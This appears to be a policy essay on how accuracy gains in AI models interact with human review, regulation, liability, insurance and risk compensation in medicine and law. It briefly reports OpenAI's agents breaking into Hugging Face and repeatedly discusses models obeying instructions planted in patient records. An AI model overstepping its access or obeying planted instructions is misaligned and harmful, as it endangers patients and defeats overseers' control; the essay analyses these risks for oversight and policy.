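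The closest human evidence Lijo discusses is an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. A third group, which also received an overview of how to prompt the model, was faster still and right only 60.0% of the time. These results are consistent with over-trust, but the consultants may also have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment had no consequences for them.

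### The arithmetic of review

As a hypothetical example, suppose a new model cuts ordinary errors from 10% of outputs to 2%, and reviewers become less careful as a result. Suppose also that 1% of outputs from both the old and new models contain a different kind of failure, such as obeying a hidden instruction. No trial has measured how often reviewers would catch these errors.

| | Older model | More accurate model |
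|---|---|---|
| Outputs with an ordinary error | 10% | 2% |
| Share of faults that reviewers catch | 80% | 30% |
| Ordinary errors that get through | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Outputs with the other failure | 1% | 1% |
| Other failures that get through | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The share of ordinary errors that get through still falls by 0.6 percentage points. It could not rise in this example, because only 2% would get through even if reviewers stopped checking. But the other failure gets through three and a half times as often, an increase of 0.5 points. The total hardly changes, and total harm increases if the other failure is on average more than 1.2 times as harmful as an ordinary error.

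This result doesn't require complacency. In Lijo's example, the careful worker finds 92% of errors with the older model and 58% with the better one. If the same reading finds the other failure equally often, the share of outputs where that failure goes undetected rises from about 0.08% to 0.42%, while the share with undetected ordinary errors stays at 0.85%. A worker who knew about the other failure would check longer, but one who had seen only the model's accuracy score would have no reason to.

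The weakest assumption in both examples is that reviewers catch the two kinds of fault equally often. In the paediatric trial, clinicians caught 82% of one kind of error and 27% of another. Reading less carefully is most dangerous when a careful reader would find the fault and a hurried one would miss it. It makes less difference if a hidden instruction causes a model to leave an allergy out of a summary, because even a careful reader may not notice, or to order a drug that the patient obviously doesn't need, because a quick glance may be enough to catch it.

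The example also assumes that a person sees every output. Under the Utah pilots' plans, physicians would review only a sample of prescriptions once the software has performed well, so they could not catch faults in the rest.

### Can review stay effective?

A general warning from a hospital to its doctors that the model makes mistakes may have little effect. Lijo told some of the misinformed AI reviewers to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Giving people the true error rate is more honest, but if the model is very accurate, the low rate gives them a reason to check less.

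A warning about a particular output is more promising, because it shows the doctor what to check. It depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, and the most accurate agent on Princeton's leaderboard did little better than chance at giving its wrong answers lower confidence. Such a warning is also unlikely to help with a planted instruction, since being fooled wouldn't necessarily lower the model's reported confidence. None of the trials above tested these warnings on doctors.

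Linked sources make checking easier, which in Lijo's model means fewer errors go uncaught. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) offers the best evidence that they can reduce errors. Reviewers with an assistant that cited its sources were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than unaided reviewers. They made 48% fewer errors about the debtor's address and 62% fewer about the balance owed. Some of this gain presumably came from the assistant's own findings, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the links.

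A link to a source helps readers check a statement, but it does not help them notice that something has been left out. Explanations that offer no source to check are less dependable than links. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* finds that explaining an AI's recommendation does not consistently reduce misplaced trust and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice.

Planting test errors among real outputs could counter the effect of errors being rare. If natural errors occur in 2% of drafts, adding a false statement to another 8% would bring the rate back to 10%. The hospital could also measure how many of the planted errors its doctors catch, which it can't learn from counting edits. But it would have to remove every planted error that a doctor misses before it reaches a patient, and the extra checking would use up some of the time that the better model saved.

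Researchers have used planted errors mainly to measure how well people detect mistakes, so there is little evidence yet that planting errors keeps reviewers of language models alert. The planted errors would also have to include the faults that worry the hospital, because doctors who practise on wrong doses may get better at finding those without getting better at noticing a hidden instruction.

A second model can check every output without getting tired, and it is good at finding some faults. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them, and the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the figures don't show how much time a person would spend dismissing them.

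Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in checks of clinical notes. They gave AI judges pairs of notes that differed by one planted fault, and counted how often the judge scored the faulty note lower. The judges did so 79% to 94% of the time when the fault was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where random guessing would give 50%.

The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. On real notes from three commercial AI scribes, it flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission. It also flagged 22.4% of notes in which an earlier audit had found nothing, though the audit may have missed omissions in some of them.

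Second models do much worse when the task requires judging what a document should contain. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of the instruction files that guide software agents. Three AI reviewers together raised only 6.9% of the 1,912 concerns people had raised. A second model therefore works better as an addition to human review than as a replacement for it. It may also read the same patient record as the first model, and so be exposed to any instruction planted in it.

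Expert reviewers catch more AI errors than novices, but they still miss many. In Dratsch's experiment, when the AI was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but were still wrong more than half the time. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians resisted misleading AI explanations better than laypeople, but deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view.

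A hospital could therefore ask doctors to record a diagnosis before the software shows its own. This would also keep them in practice, which addresses Bainbridge's worry about lost skills. It would save less time than letting them start from the model's answer. It also suits diagnosis better than paperwork, because a doctor who had already written a note wouldn't need the model's draft.

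## What else decides whether an accurate model is used?

Doctors, lawyers and engineers who review a model's output are one safeguard, but buyers, regulators, courts and insurers can also keep an accurate model out of high-stakes work or make it expensive to use. Better factual reliability alone can get a model into a hospital too early if these institutions test only accuracy, or nothing, but not if they test robustness, honesty under pressure and controllability.

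### How widely businesses use AI

Estimates of the share of businesses that use AI ranged from 18% to 89% in 2026 surveys, mainly because the surveys sampled different groups. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports 18%, based on about 117,000 US employers that responded to the Census Bureau last winter. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports 69%, based on nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy McKinsey, reports 89%, based on 1,719 people in 97 countries.

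The Census Bureau's survey covers every kind of employer outside farming, including shops with two staff, while more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Larger firms are much more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the 18% of firms using AI employed about 32% of workers. By October 2026, 40.7% of US firms with 250 or more employees used it, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Only about one in ten businesses answered the Census Bureau's questions, so even the largest survey may misjudge how many firms use AI. Its trend is probably more reliable. The share of all firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% until May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and reached 24.6% by early October,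 according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied.

Most of this use is light. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over three years. Of the US firms that use AI, 66% use it only to help workers with their tasks. That figure is the closest these surveys come to measuring assisted use, but it doesn't show whether anyone approves the AI's output.

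McKinsey's figures on agents are more useful for judging whether accuracy is what limits use. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of large organisations using agents beyond the pilot stage rose from 27% to 40%, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. Both groups could buy the same models, with the same errors, so something else must explain the difference, such as money, technical staff or the kind of work that large companies do. Better accuracy may still have been necessary for the growth at large organisations, but it wasn't enough to raise the share at smaller ones.

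### What businesses say holds them back

*Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, by Smith, reports that about 63% of firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months said it did not apply to their work. Lack of knowledge and worries about privacy or security came next, at roughly 22% each, followed by cost (7%) and a lack of skilled workers (6%). Smith notes that the state's results closely track national ones. A roofing company that says AI does not apply more likely means that it has no use for AI, though a firm might also say this because AI makes too many mistakes.

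In a 2025 survey that Stanford HAI ran with McKinsey, 62% of companies that want to expand their use of agents named security and risk as a main obstacle. Technical limitations and regulatory uncertainty followed at 38% each, gaps in tools for control at 36% and budgets at 34%. "Security and risk" could include the risk of wrong answers, so the survey doesn't fully separate accuracy from other concerns. Even so, it suggests that buyers consider more than factual errors.

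What the same companies do about these risks is less reassuring.

| Risk | Consider it relevant | Are working to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% |

Nearly as many companies work on inaccuracy as worry about it. For unintended actions, which fall under controllability, only about two-thirds as many companies act as worry. Concern about inaccuracy rose by 14 percentage points in a year, even though models were improving. Companies may have been using AI where errors do more harm, or had more chances to see it fail.

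Going by these figures, businesses seem to manage the most visible fault first, which supports one part of the case for concern. But the figures cover businesses in general, many of which don't let agents act at all and so have little reason to guard against unintended actions. Tinkoff and colleagues report that the companies with the largest reported profits from AI are much more likely than others to work on the risk of unauthorised actions. This suggests that companies work more on control as they use AI more, though it may also mean that well-run companies do both.

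Companies also think they are getting worse at dealing with failures. In Stanford HAI's survey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2025, the same share as a year earlier, but the share rating their response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%.

Buyers have little published data for comparing models on these properties. Stanford HAI checked which results seven developers had published for their leading models. Nearly all the models had published scores on common capability tests, but only one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had results for more than two of nine common tests of safety and responsible behaviour. Developers run other safety tests, and some publish long system cards, but a hospital cannot easily compare suppliers that used different tests.

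Cost can also keep an accurate model out of use. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. The price per unit of text has fallen, but companies now process so much more text that their bills have grown. The most accurate settings usually generate the most text, because the model reasons for longer. A clinic may therefore run a cheaper, less reliable model than the ones at the top of the leaderboards.

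### Do institutions wait for evidence?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers who also worked on the agent reliability tests, make the best-known case that AI will spread slowly in high-stakes work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, developing products from it and spreading those products through an economy. Methods can improve within months, but organisations need years to change their workflows, training and rules. They argue that safety-critical fields are slower still because errors there have serious consequences and institutions and regulators demand evidence. Many predictive systems in these fields still use decades-old statistical techniques.

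One of their examples is Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already suspected. The example shows why a careful institution would want to test a tool on its own patients. It also weakens the argument, because many hospitals had installed the tool before outside researchers found the problem.

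Other evidence points to faster adoption. Physicians and US nuclear plants took up AI quickly for reading and paperwork. Kent Applied reports that the share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026, which was higher than the share for all US businesses. But the sector includes nurseries and home-care agencies, and a clinic counts as a user even if it uses AI only to write advertisements.

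Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably reply that having a tool differs from depending on it. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The executives' 1.5 hours a week fit the same pattern. In medicine, law and infrastructure, almost all the rapid growth has been in assisted use, and autonomous use of language models remains rare. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong for autonomous use but weak for drafting, searching and summarising.

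Even a cautious institution can test for the wrong thing. Utah reviews prescribing software in stages, for example, but the reviews provide little information about how well the software resists manipulation. The order in which safeguards arrive depends on which properties institutions measure, as well as how long they take.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers more of these properties than any other law considered here. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes certain uses in critical infrastructure, the courts and medical devices:

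- **Accuracy:** the system must reach an appropriate level, and the provider must state that level and how it measured it.
- **Robustness:** the system must cope as far as possible with errors, faults and inconsistencies.
- **Cybersecurity:** it must resist attempts to exploit its weaknesses, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.
- **Human oversight:** the people in charge must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

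These duties are law, but they do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The extension gives businesses time to apply technical standards, many of which are still unfinished. As a result, the most accurate models so far have arrived at least a year before these duties require their users to show anything besides accuracy.

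The Act sets no numerical threshold for accuracy, which is reasonable for a law that covers both exam marking and water supply. A bigger limitation is that providers assess their own compliance for most stand-alone systems, including those in infrastructure and the courts. The Act requires an outside body only for high-risk systems in regulated products and for some biometric systems. A company selling software to a water utility could therefore run its own tests of the software's defences against attack and declare them adequate. False declarations can lead to fines, but usually only after something has prompted an authority to investigate.

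No separate legal duty requires a model to stay honest under pressure. A model that abandons a correct diagnosis when a senior doctor objects arguably fails the robustness requirement, but the provider doesn't have to test for this. Much legal work also falls outside the high-risk category, which covers AI that helps judges research and interpret the law but not research tools used by lawyers.

The amendment narrowed the category further. AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts automatically as a safety component if its failure would not endanger health or safety. That condition is hard to apply to advice. If a search tool gives an engineer the wrong pressure limit from a manual, a pipe could burst, but only if the engineer acts on the answer, so a supplier could argue that the danger comes from the engineer's decision. The amendment also relaxed a duty relevant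 to complacency. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to support staff in learning about it.

A separate part of the Act applies to general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, carry out adversarial tests and reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole. The postponement does not cover these duties, and the amendment strengthened the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises compliance. These duties are the clearest legal requirement to attack models and record the results, but they concern large-scale dangers, so a weakness that endangered one hospital's patients might not qualify.

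### Medical software in the United States

US law exempts much clinical software from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), regardless of its accuracy. Under a 2016 statute, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it works with medical information, does not analyse medical images or signals, makes its recommendations to a health professional, and lets that professional independently review the basis for them.

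The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding, and the FDA could change it again without a new law.

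The exemption therefore depends on whether a doctor *can* check the software. The guidance recommends that developers describe how they validated it, but the agency does not have to see the results before a hospital starts using it. A model that follows instructions hidden in a patient's file can qualify as easily as one that does not. This helps explain why clinical software could spread with so few measurements of its errors. The exemption also relies heavily on the doctor's review, which even trained physicians do imperfectly.

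Software that advises patients directly, or that acts without a professional, generally can't use this exemption. The FDA can then require evidence that the software is safe and effective, and since 2023 it has also been able to require cybersecurity plans for devices that connect to the internet. So federal rules restrict assisted use very little and autonomous use much more, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

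### Lawsuits

Unlike approval, liability comes after the harm, and it can be based on any property of the model that caused it, including ones no regulator thought to test.

In a malpractice case, a patient has to show that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonable doctor would have, and that this caused an injury. More accurate software could raise that standard, because a court might one day find it careless to ignore a system that diagnoses better than most doctors. A court can already find it careless to follow such a system blindly. Neither rule helps the doctor find out whether the software is easy to manipulate.

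Product liability law can hold the company that made the software responsible for harm caused by defects. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a chatbot go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software and AI. Courts deciding whether a product is defective under the directive must consider cybersecurity requirements, so the law will cover one part of robustness for European patients a year before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply.

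In the broadest test so far, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

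Only the claim about medical advice mainly concerns factual reliability. Encouraging a delusion is closer to a failure of honesty under pressure, because the model goes along with a false belief it could have corrected. If the states win, developers will have a financial reason to improve honesty under pressure, which the EU and the FDA don't test separately. These are still allegations, and they concern a consumer chatbot that people can use without anyone else's approval.

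The threat of a lawsuit gives a company less reason to test its product when few injured people sue. Under a formula from the American case *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose that an attack test costs $100,000 and lowers the chance of a $3 million injury by ten percentage points. The test prevents $300,000 of expected harm, so the company should run it. But Localio and colleagues found in 1991 that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals filed a claim. If 2% of injured people sue and all of them win, the test saves the company only $6,000 in expected damages.

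The share could be even lower for an injury that began with a planted instruction, because a patient who receives the wrong drug may never learn that the software had read a tampered document. An invented court case, by contrast, is easy to find. Liability is therefore likely to discourage visible errors more than hidden weaknesses, unless companies must keep records that would reveal the cause.

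### Insurance

Insurers could in principle do the testing that patients and courts can't, because they lose money when a customer's software fails. Some have chosen to exclude AI risks from their coverage instead. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers could choose to add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

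Such an exclusion applies to accurate and inaccurate models alike. One reason for it is that many AI losses may occur at once. Suppose 10,000 clinics each have an independent 1% chance of a claim in a given year. The insurer can expect about 100 claims and will rarely see more than 130. Now suppose all the clinics use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone finds a trick that works on all of them. The average is still 100 claims a year, but there are none in most years and 10,000 in about one year in 100. Reducing everyday errors would not remove that danger. An insurer would also need to know how robust the model is and how quickly the clinics could switch it off.

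Other insurers sell cover for AI, but they measure different things. In 2025 the *Financial Times* described a policy from the start-up Armilla, sold through Lloyd's of London, that could pay out if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, instead ties its cover to a standard that includes regular attacks by outside testers. If hospitals had to buy this second type of insurance, it would be one of the few checks on robustness before an accident. For now, a hospital whose policy excludes AI can still use the technology and bear any losses itself.

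### Checks on the developers

The checks described so far apply mostly to companies that sell or use a product. In the United States, most checks on the developers of the underlying models are voluntary.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). The accord's controls are voluntary and "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

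The accord had no dates until December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has now agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

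The accord's safeguards mainly concern whether companies can control their models. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the safeguards should monitor models' alignment "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's agents did this in July when they broke into Hugging Face. But each company sets its own minimum standards and hires its own auditor, so the value of the accord depends on what the auditors examine and how much they publish. The accord also does not cover the many firms that turn models into products. Epic, Doctronic and Harvey have not signed, and neither has Microsoft, which built the diagnostic system that outperformed physicians.

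Outside evaluators already work inside two of the labs, also by agreement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

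These evaluators can see things a customer can't, including how well a lab monitors its own models. This access matters because material that Anthropic withheld from the public had already led METR to a less favourable view of the company's monitoring. But the evaluators study the developer's models and safeguards, not the finished product that a clinic buys. A lab can also end a voluntary arrangement.

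Two proposals from November 2026 would go further, but neither is law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would make risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside labs compulsory for the leading developers. It would also let the government block risky training and make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic could afford compulsory audits more easily than a small rival, but the objection applies less to rules that cover only the largest labs.

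OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If a model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N pieces of text that come next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

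Under this plan, gains in capability would have to wait for safeguards, which would reverse the order that worries critics. Its weakness is that it measures capability by perplexity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model resists manipulation or stays within its instructions, so the plan would depend on how the labs defined adequate safeguards. And a limit based on superhuman ability would not constrain the weaker models that hospitals already use.

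### Which properties the gates test

In the table, "tested" means that someone other than the seller tests a property or examines the test results before use. "Declared" means that a company only has to state or document it, and "ignored" means that nobody has to consider it. "Unclear" means that the published commitments are too vague to tell. The table omits the two November proposals because they are not yet binding. Honesty under pressure gets the weakest scrutiny, since no law in the table requires an outside test of it before use and the only gate likely to provide one is voluntary.

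| Gate | Status | Factual reliability | Robustness | Honesty under pressure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most stand-alone high-risk systems | Law, from December 2027 | Declared | Declared | Ignored | Declared |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in products | Law, from August 2028 | Tested | Tested | Ignored | Tested |
| FDA exemption for decision support | Law, with non-binding guidance | Declared | Ignored | Ignored | Declared |
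| Malpractice and product liability | Law | Only after harm | Only after harm | Only after harm | Only after harm |
| Insurers' AI exclusions | Private contract | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Declared |
| Evaluators inside labs | Voluntary | Unclear | Unclear | Probably tested | Tested |

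## When can a partial gain in safety raise total harm?

Few of these gates hold a company fully accountable for failures other than factual errors, so a company deciding whether to use a model weighs the benefits against only part of the harm. An improvement in one safety property can then lead to a use that does more harm than good, even if no other property has got worse.

### A small model of the decision

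Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let its AI assistant send drug orders straight to the pharmacy. Let B be the service's yearly value, v the expected cost of its factual errors, and h the expected cost of its other failures, such as obeying a planted instruction, all in millions of dollars. The hospital bears all of v because wrong doses are fairly easy to trace. It bears only a share k of h, and the rest falls on patients or other people who may never learn the cause.

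The hospital deploys the assistant when B is greater than v + kh, but society gains only when B is greater than v + h.

With B = 5, h = 4, k = 0.25 and v = 6, the hospital expects costs of 7 and leaves the assistant switched off. If a better model cuts v to 2, the hospital expects costs of 3 and switches it on, but the full cost is 6, so society loses 1 a year. If h had been 2, the hospital would have made the same choice and society would have gained 1 a year.

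Total harm rises in both cases, from zero to 6 in the first and to 4 in the second, because almost any new activity does some harm. A rise in total harm therefore shows that a deployment was a mistake only if the added harm outweighs the benefit.

Harmful uses are those whose value lies between v + kh and v + h. This band is (1 − k)h wide, or 3 in the first example, and a fall in v lowers it without narrowing it. When v is 6, the band runs from 7 to 10, and when v falls to 2, it runs from 3 to 6. The drug-ordering assistant, worth 5, then enters the band and goes ahead at a loss. A use worth 8 was already under way at a net loss of 2, and it now brings a net gain of 2, because any use already under way gains the whole fall in v.

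The overall effect depends on how many uses are new and how many already exist. Suppose 100 possible uses have values spread evenly from 0 to 10, and h is 4 and k is 0.25 for all of them.

| Cost of factual errors per use (v) | Uses deployed | Total harm | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 120 | −25 |
| 6 | 30 | 300 | −45 |
| 4 | 50 | 400 | −25 |
| 3 | 60 | 420 | 0 |
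| 2 | 70 | 420 | 35 |
| 0 | 90 | 360 | 135 |

The first gains in accuracy leave society worse off, because every new use they make possible falls in the harmful band. Once v drops below 6, further gains help, since the benefit to existing uses outweighs the loss from new ones. But net value doesn't return to its starting level until v reaches 3. Total harm keeps rising for a while after net value starts to recover.

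AI-assisted drafting and searching resemble the lower rows of the table, because many doctors and lawyers already use AI for these tasks. Autonomous use in medicine is closer to the top rows. Few such uses exist today, so a gain in accuracy would mainly lead to new uses rather than improve existing ones.

### What the model leaves out

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives reasons to think that k is below 1. It notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of AI's potential harms fall on third parties. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) reaches a similar result with a formal model in which adoption is inefficient when firms do not take all the social damage into account. Neither source gives a value of k for hospitals. In the example, the harmful use goes ahead whenever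 k is below (B − v)/h, which is 0.75.

A deployer can also give too little weight to h because it underestimates the danger. If a hospital takes a good accuracy score as evidence that the software is safe in general, the new model lowers both v and the hospital's estimate of h. The hospital will then adopt uses that the formula above would have ruled out.

Some of the benefits may also go to other people, which has the opposite effect. Suppose the hospital receives only 40% of B because most of the value goes to patients who would otherwise have had no doctor. In the version with h = 2, it then weighs a benefit of 2 against costs of 2.5 and doesn't use the assistant, even though using it would have brought society a net gain of 1.

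Finally, the model holds h constant while v falls. If the new version also reduces the other failures enough to bring h below 3, the assistant becomes worth having. This is a realistic possibility, because GPT-6 Astra improved on several such failures at least as fast as on hallucination. But h could rise if staff check a more accurate assistant less.

### Risk compensation

So far the hospital has had only two options, but it can also respond to better software by using it for more dangerous drugs or supervising it less. This is called risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this work and adds that the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR stock car racing.

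The post explains the size of the effect with a model of a single AI developer. Other people do an amount S of safety work, and the developer then chooses a capability level C. The system avoids catastrophe with probability e^(−C/S), which falls with more capability and rises with more safety work. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer, the world without the system is worth w, and a system that works is worth C + w.

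The developer therefore maximises (C + w)e^(−C/S). Its best choice is C = S − w, or no system if S is less than w. If it builds one, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−(1 − w/S)). Suppose w is 1. When S is also 1, the developer builds nothing and there is no danger. When S is 2, it chooses C = 1 and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 61%. When S is 4, it chooses C = 3 and the chance falls to 47%. Each addition to safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, even though the developer is acting sensibly by its own standards.

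This result depends on capability having no ceiling. If C cannot exceed 3, a developer at that limit cannot use further safety work to raise capability. The chance of avoiding catastrophe then recovers to 74% at S = 10 and reaches 97% at S = 100.

Aviation seems to have followed this path. Hardly anyone would fly if planes crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so the first safety improvements led to more crashes by making flight popular. Later improvements greatly reduced the risk of each flight, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. The post suggests that making heroin safer could still increase total deaths. Heroin kills fewer people than alcohol today, but might kill more if it were only as dangerous as alcohol, because far more people would use it.

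Compensation can be large only if fear of failure is holding people back a great deal. One commenter on the post calls this "meaningful restraint" and doubts that AI developers show much of it. If they are already going almost as fast as they can, safety work is simply good. The post agrees that there is little restraint today but suggests this could change once systems offer much larger benefits and pose much larger risks. It also predicts that compensation will be only partial in most fields, in part because people take time to respond and the risk is lower in the meantime.

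Hospitals deploy AI more cautiously than developers do. Almost none let a language model prescribe without approval, presumably in part because they fear harming patients. Risk compensation is therefore a more pressing concern among the buyers of AI in high-stakes fields than among the companies that build it. A consumer chatbot with a billion users has little room left to expand, so a fall in its error rate should mostly mean fewer errors for those users.

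### When companies compete

Rivalry can strengthen risk compensation, because a cautious company may lose its market to a bolder one. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three colleagues built the safety-performance tradeoff model to study this. According to Modeling Cooperation, a group that turned the model into an interactive tool, each company chooses a point on a curve showing the best performance it can get at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk can build a more capable product, which is more likely to beat its rival's if the company avoids disaster.

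A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at every level of performance. If the companies kept performance constant, everyone would be safer. But extra performance also adds less risk than before, and each company knows that its rival can take advantage of this.

In a simplified version with two equal companies, the benefit vanishes. The companies choose performance levels x and y. The first company wins the market with probability x/(x + y), and its product avoids disaster with probability e^(−cx), where c is the risk per unit of performance. Each company tries to maximise its chance of both winning and avoiding disaster. They settle at x = y = 1/(2c), so cx is one half and the winner's product has a 39% chance of disaster, whatever c is.

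If c falls from 0.1 to 0.05, both companies raise performance from 5 to 10 and the danger stays at 39%. Neither gains an advantage over the other. The breakthrough gives customers a more capable product when nothing goes wrong, but it doesn't make anyone safer.

Now suppose that the technology cannot deliver performance above 5. The companies cannot respond to the breakthrough by raising performance further, so the chance of disaster falls to 22%. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit the performance boundary. A safety advance helps most when companies care little about safety, because they already operate at the boundary. If companies hold back somewhat, a small advance may only encourage them to take more risk. In some scenarios, total safety starts to rise only after the cost of safety has fallen far enough for companies to reach the boundary.

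In this model a safety advance can increase total risk, though Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice. It requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which analyses competition between states, is less reassuring. It concludes that when competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, efforts to make those technologies safer will be "attenuated or reversed by risk compensation". In the hospital example above, a safety gain raises total harm without any race, because the deployer bears only part of the harm.

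Law leaves less room for this kind of competition than medicine does. Because American lawyers are responsible for their filings, a company can't sell a more accurate product by offering to remove the lawyer. That rule works like a performance boundary, and most of the gain in accuracy should go into better filings. The limit on prescribing software can change. If one company gets permission to drop physician review, its rivals have a commercial reason to ask for the same.

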